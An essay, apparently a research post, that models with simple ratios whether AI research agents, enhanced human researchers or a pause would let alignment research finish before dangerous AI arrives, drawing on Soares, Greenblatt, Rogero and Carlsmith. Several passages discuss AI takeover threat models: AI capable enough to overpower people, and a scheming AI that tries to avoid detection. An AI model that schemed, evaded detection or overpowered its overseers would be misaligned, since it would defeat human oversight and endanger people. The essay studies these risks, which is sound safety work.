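Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment research will take *A* more years to succeed and AI will become dangerous in *C* years. Assume that *A* is greater than *C*, since otherwise alignment would finish in time without help. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an essay that compares the problem with the Apollo programme in person-years of effort, estimates that the work is about 10–20% done and not on track to finish in time.

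Building a research agent brings dangerous AI forward by *d* years. The finished agent then makes alignment research *a* times as fast and, because capabilities researchers use it too, capabilities research *c* times as fast. So *d* measures the built-in cost and *c* the downstream cost. If the agent is ready at once, alignment takes *A*/*a* years and dangerous AI arrives in (*C* − *d*)/*c* years. Alignment finishes first only if *A*/*a* is the smaller number, which means

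*a*/*c* > *A*/(*C* − *d*)

If *A* is 30, *C* is 10 and *d* is 1, the agent must speed up alignment more than 30/9, or about 3.3, times as much as it speeds up capabilities. If it doesn't speed up capabilities at all, making alignment 3.4 times as fast is just enough, because alignment then takes 8.8 years and dangerous AI takes 9. If it doubles the pace of capabilities research, it must make alignment at least 6.7 times as fast.

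If somebody else would have built the agent anyway, *d* is 0, but the ratio falls only to 3.0 because most of it comes from alignment already being 20 years behind. Habryka's highest estimate of how far ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward was 16 weeks, and a built-in cost of that size would raise the ratio from 3.0 to 3.1. The downstream cost can be much larger. An agent that doubles the pace of capabilities research turns ten years into five, which is as bad as a built-in cost of five years. On these numbers, a group should worry more about who will use its agent than about the advance it makes by building it.

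The time lost to the agent matters more when little time is left. If *A* were 9 and *C* were 3, losing one year would raise the ratio from 3.0 to 4.5. The loss also matters when alignment would be solved only shortly before dangerous AI arrived. If alignment needed 9.5 years and dangerous AI were 10 years away, alignment would be solved in time without help, but an agent that took away one of those years and sped up both fields equally would make it too late.

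If alignment starts behind, equal speed-ups never put it ahead, because *a*/*c* is then 1 and *A*/(*C* − *d*) is always more than 1 when *A* is greater than *C*. An agent could easily make *a*/*c* less than 1. In the earlier example, agents took over 60% of capabilities research but only 30% of safety research. Capabilities research ran 2.2 times as fast and safety research 1.4 times as fast, so *a*/*c* was about 0.6. For *a*/*c* to reach 3.3 with capabilities research still running 2.2 times as fast, agents working at ten times human speed would have to take over about 96% of alignment research.

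By the same model, alignment researchers should use agents that already exist. If companies will use these agents to double the pace of capabilities research regardless of what anyone else does, alignment researchers who refuse to use them are left with a ratio of 0.5, and any help from the agents would raise that ratio.

### Paying in delay instead

Now suppose that enhanced researchers arrive after *L* years, with no built-in cost. Until then both fields continue at today's pace, so when the researchers start work alignment needs *A* − *L* more years and dangerous AI is *C* − *L* years away. If they then make alignment *a* times as fast and capabilities *c* times as fast, alignment finishes first only if

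*a*/*c* > (*A* − *L*)/(*C* − *L*)

This applies only if *C* is greater than *L*. If dangerous AI is 10 years away and it takes 20 years to develop the methods and for the researchers to grow up, they arrive too late. Even if they could start in 5 years, they would need a ratio of 25/5, or 5, which is more than the agent's 3.3, because alignment would still be 20 years behind with only 5 years left to catch up.

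A long pause changes this. Suppose governments slow AI enough that *C* becomes 60. If *A* stayed at 30, alignment would finish first without any help. But alignment research might slow down too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes supporters of racing as arguing that alignment progress depends on having more capable AI to study and work with, so slowing AI also slows alignment. If *A* rises to 80 for this reason and *L* stays at 20, the enhanced researchers need a ratio of 60/40, or 1.5.

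To compare the two kinds of cost, we can ask how large a built-in cost would leave an agent needing the same ratio as the enhanced researchers. Setting *A*/(*C* − *d*) equal to (*A* − *L*)/(*C* − *L*) and solving for *d* gives

*d* = *L*(*A* − *C*)/(*A* − *L*)

With the numbers for the pause, this is 20 × 20/60, or about 6.7 years. So waiting 20 years for help raises the required ratio only as much as bringing dangerous AI forward by 6.7 years. A year of waiting does less harm than dangerous AI arriving a year sooner, because alignment researchers can still do a year's ordinary work while they wait.

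| Time needed at the starting pace | Source of help | Ratio alignment needs |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment 30 years, dangerous AI 10 | Agent that others would have built anyway | 3.0 |
| | Agent that brings danger forward by 1 year | 3.3 |
| | Enhanced researchers after 20 years | None is enough |
| Alignment 80 years, dangerous AI 60 | Agent that already exists | 1.3 |
| | Agent that brings danger forward by 1 year | 1.4 |
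| | Agent that brings danger forward by 6.7 years | 1.5 |
| | Enhanced researchers after 20 years | 1.5 |

The agent needs the lower ratio unless its built-in cost is very large. Enhancement could still be the better choice, because the two kinds of help may achieve different ratios. Enhanced researchers might be much better than agents at conceptual work, and people may have more reason to trust them. But if enhancement is open to everyone and capabilities researchers benefit as much as alignment researchers, its ratio is 1, which isn't enough even with the pause.

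### The same facts decide both questions

The critics' objection compares an agent that has a built-in cost with enhancement that has none. In practice, this choice may seldom come up.

If companies are going to build the agents anyway, enhancing human researchers instead would prevent little of the capabilities advance, and the enhanced researchers would probably arrive after the race is over. If governments can arrange a pause of several decades, enhanced researchers have time to grow up, but nobody then needs to advance capabilities by building better agents either. Alignment researchers would be in no hurry and could keep using the agents that existed when the pause began.

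The two routes could also work together in a long pause. Suppose that existing agents make alignment research 1.2 times as fast and leave capabilities research at its old pace. After 20 years, 24 years' worth of alignment work is done and 56 years' worth remains, while dangerous AI is 40 years away. The required ratio is now 1.4 instead of 1.5. The agents still supply a factor of 1.2, so enhanced researchers have to add only a factor of about 1.17.

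If dangerous AI is decades away even without a pause, for instance because progress stalls, enhanced researchers could arrive in time. An AI agent good enough to help might still be an advance that no one else was about to make, so this is the case where its effect on capabilities matters most to the choice between the two. Few people who follow the companies' progress in 2026 expect dangerous AI to take that long.

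### Work that more hands cannot speed up

The model assumes that enough help can shorten any research. Nate Soares rejects this assumption in response to people who defend their work by saying that it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities. In his example, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that 180 people could do in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, because each step in a piece depends on the one before.

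The four long pieces take 25 years even if all the parallel work is done, so there is just enough time for them if AGI is 26 years away. If a project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AGI forward by two years, only 24 years remain and alignment fails. The project did 90% of the work in person-years, which would be a tenfold speed-up by the earlier arithmetic, but it did not reduce the number of calendar years alignment takes.

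Soares thinks that studying the behaviour of existing models is mostly parallel work, which many people can do at once, while developing a theory of minds, or finding the right concepts for thinking about them, is more serial. He points out that a generation of scientists has sometimes had to grow up with a flawed framework before anyone in their field could move beyond it. The agents in Anthropic's two studies did parallel work, with many of them testing training methods at the same time, so their results are weak evidence that agents could shorten the serial part.

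A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what succeeding at AI safety will involve, suggests that AIs could run themselves much faster on problems that need a lot of serial time. An AI that thought 40 times as fast as a person could do 25 years of thinking in seven and a half months. This would answer Soares if the long pieces consist only of thought. It helps less if they depend on slow experiments or on people understanding each step before the next. Fast copies of one model might also spend their 25 years working within the same flawed framework, because they would have no newcomers to get the field out of it.

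Soares's example favours a pause over either route. Given 60 years, even unenhanced people could finish the pieces that take 25 years. Enhanced researchers might finish them sooner if they found the right concepts more quickly, but they would not be available for about 20 years.

### Twenty years of AI labour

Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates whether AI labour could keep alignment ahead without a pause, using a hypothetical in the comments on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), a defence of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He imagines a company that spends 5% of its resources on reducing the risk of an AI takeover, never raises that share for long, and eventually has AI capable enough to take over all safety work. He asks whether people could align this AI well enough to trust it, and whether it could then keep its successors aligned while 95% of resources went to other work,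 mainly capabilities.

On the first question, he put the chance of failure at about 70% if the company divided its safety effort as he expected, and about 25% if it divided it ideally. He later thought one of the figures behind the 70% was too pessimistic. On the second, he guessed that the AIs would succeed if they could do the equivalent of 20 years of continuous work, with more than 100,000 of them working in parallel, before capabilities rose by another three standard deviations.

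If each AI works 40 times as fast as a person, 20 years of work takes six months. Greenblatt thought it about 65% likely that capabilities would rise that far within six months, which would be too soon. But the AIs would improve as capabilities rose. He supposed they would work about three times as fast after one standard deviation of improvement and ten times as fast after two. If their speed keeps growing at that rate, it averages about nine times the starting speed, and the work takes about three weeks. Capabilities probably wouldn't rise that far in three weeks, so he gave this stage an 80% chance of going well. Multiplying the chances for the two stages gives an overall chance of success of about 24% with the expected division of safety effort and 60% with the ideal one.

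Greenblatt called his modelling badly oversimplified, and Habryka found a large inconsistency in it. The model had 100,000 AIs working for 20 years, or 2 million AI-years, but Greenblatt had earlier spoken of a million AIs working for 100 years each, or 100 million AI-years. Habryka thought nobody could get that much work without a substantial pause. Greenblatt answered that a difference of this size was within his margin of error. But if each AI needed 100 years instead of 20, the three weeks would become more than three months, and the capabilities advance would be much more likely to outweigh the gain to alignment.

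Eli Lifland, a forecaster, pointed out that Greenblatt had treated the speed of capabilities progress and the difficulty of alignment as unrelated. If research labour produces little progress in one field, it probably produces little in the other. In the simple model, suppose that *a* and *c* are each equally likely to be 2 or 8. If they are independent, the chance that *a* is 8 and *c* is 2 is one in four, giving a ratio of 4, which is above the 3.3 that alignment needs. If they are always equal, the ratio is always 1 and alignment never catches up. The connection therefore makes alignment less likely to close a large gap, but also less likely to lose a lead if it has one.

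In his sequence *Against Muddling Through*, Joe Rogero replied to the hypothetical. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he fears that AI able to solve alignment would also be able to defeat humanity. He puts this at about 70% likely, regardless of how many copies shared the work or how long they took. He also expects that by the time AI could take over the research, people would have done about 0.1% of the work needed to align a superintelligence.

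Rogero's second objection is about resources. If a company puts 95% of its effort into capabilities and 5% into alignment, capabilities get 19 times as much. Unless alignment is the easier problem or its research is far more productive, the company will end up with a very capable, unaligned AI. Rogero thinks alignment research would have to be less constrained than capabilities research by several orders of magnitude to compensate. A factor of 19 is only a little over one order of magnitude, so the rest of his estimate comes from his belief that alignment is much harder.

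Greenblatt suspects that a shortage of computing power will hold back capabilities research more than alignment research. In the simple model, suppose capabilities research follows the square-root rule behind Cotra's estimate, so that nine times the labour with no extra computing power makes it three times as fast. If alignment research depended on labour alone, it would become nine times as fast. The ratio of the alignment speedup to the capabilities speedup would then be 3, and about eleven times the labour would raise it to 3.3. But this advantage disappears if alignment researchers need as many experiments as capabilities researchers, and the ratio falls below 1 if they also have to wait for people to check the results.

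Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, expected the difficulty of checking alignment work to become less of a disadvantage. He argued that alignment researchers have had worse feedback mainly because the systems they worry about don't exist yet, which will be much less true once AI can do all their work. He also expected capabilities research to involve many hard-to-check tasks by then. Greenblatt agreed in part, but thought alignment would keep some of its disadvantage because a scheming AI tries to avoid detection, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring the speed of a training method.

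### Less time with each generation

In practice, alignment researchers need enough progress at each stage to handle the AI that exists then, whereas the simple model only requires them to finish first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that faster development makes it harder to be ready at each stage. If companies develop AI twice as fast, researchers have half as much time to study each generation or work with it before the next one arrives.

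Suppose a safety team runs 100 useful experiments a month and a new generation normally arrives every eight months, so the team runs 800 experiments per generation. If generations start to arrive every four months, it runs only 400 and knows less about AI at every level of capability. An agent that doubled the team's pace would only bring the number back to 800, just as alignment still lags in the simple model when alignment and capabilities speed up equally.

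Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race also gives companies reasons to move people and AI labour out of safety research, which would reduce *a* as well as raise *c*. Much safety research also tests whether a system is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

### AI labour with a pause

Carlsmith wants to combine AI labour with what he calls capability restraint, the ability to hold back the development of more capable AI when it isn't safe. He contrasts two feedback loops. In the first, AI builds better AI. In the second, safe AI improves alignment, security and risk evaluation, which lets people safely use more capable AI to improve them further. The second loop can keep people safe by outpacing the first or by restraining it.

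Adding a pause to the simple model shows why the combination is attractive. Suppose the agents already exist and capabilities research stops for *P* years, while alignment research continues with the agents' help. Alignment finishes first if

*P* > *A*/*a* − (*C* − *d*)/*c*

With *A* at 30 and *C* at 10, people working without agents need a pause of 20 years. If building the agents uses up one year and they then triple the pace of both fields, alignment takes 10 years and dangerous AI is 3 years away, so a pause of just over 7 years is enough. If the agents make alignment six times as fast and capabilities three times as fast, the pause needed falls to just over 2 years. Neither case reaches the 3.3 ratio of alignment speedup to capabilities speedup needed to finish alignment first without a pause. The agents still shorten the pause because a year of alignment research with them achieves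 more than a year without them.

For the same reason, the timing of the pause matters. If people can manage only limited restraint, Carlsmith suggests they use it in the "sweet spot", when AI is good enough to help but still too weak to overpower them. Suppose they can pause for 2.5 years, and the agents are the faster of the two sets. If people pause before the agents exist, alignment still needs 27.5 years of work at the old pace. The agents then need about 4.6 years to finish it, but dangerous AI arrives in 3. If people wait to pause until the agents exist, alignment takes 5 years and the pause delays dangerous AI to 5.5 years.

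Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter. There may be no sweet spot, or AI may pass through it too quickly for anyone to benefit. Pausing there is also more dangerous, since the agents are close to being able to overpower people and could drive very fast capabilities progress if someone assigned them to it. An early pause may not use up people's willingness to pause again, and could make a later pause easier by giving governments practice in working together. A company that races towards the danger and promises to stop at the last moment gives others good reason to doubt that it will.

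He also worries about capabilities externalities and about companies using the promise of AI-assisted alignment as cover for reckless development. He still thinks a strategy that relies only on restraint or on human researchers has a heavy burden of proof, because it gives up the most powerful tool available. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* similarly says that rushing to hand safety work to AI is probably the best option if nobody can buy more time, but that it is hugely risky and having more time would be much better.

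In these examples, AI assistance requires a pause of 2 to 7 years. The biological route requires at least enough time for enhanced researchers to arrive and do their work, so Carlsmith doubts that people could wait for it. He adds that if it turns out to be the only way, automated research could still help by producing evidence that people need to wait.

AI labour might also shorten the wait for enhanced researchers, though enhanced children would still need time to grow up. In an exchange under Rogero's *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* (2025), Greenblatt said that if AI can't do enough alignment research safely, the remaining options are to use its labour to gain much more time or to enhance people substantially. He still mainly hopes to align AI that is just capable enough to take over the work, while trying to gain perhaps a few extra years. Rogero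 replied that neither of the remaining options seems to require AI labour. He doesn't think the prospect of AI helping with enhancement justifies letting the companies continue, but he might support narrow AI for that purpose if a treaty could define it without large loopholes.
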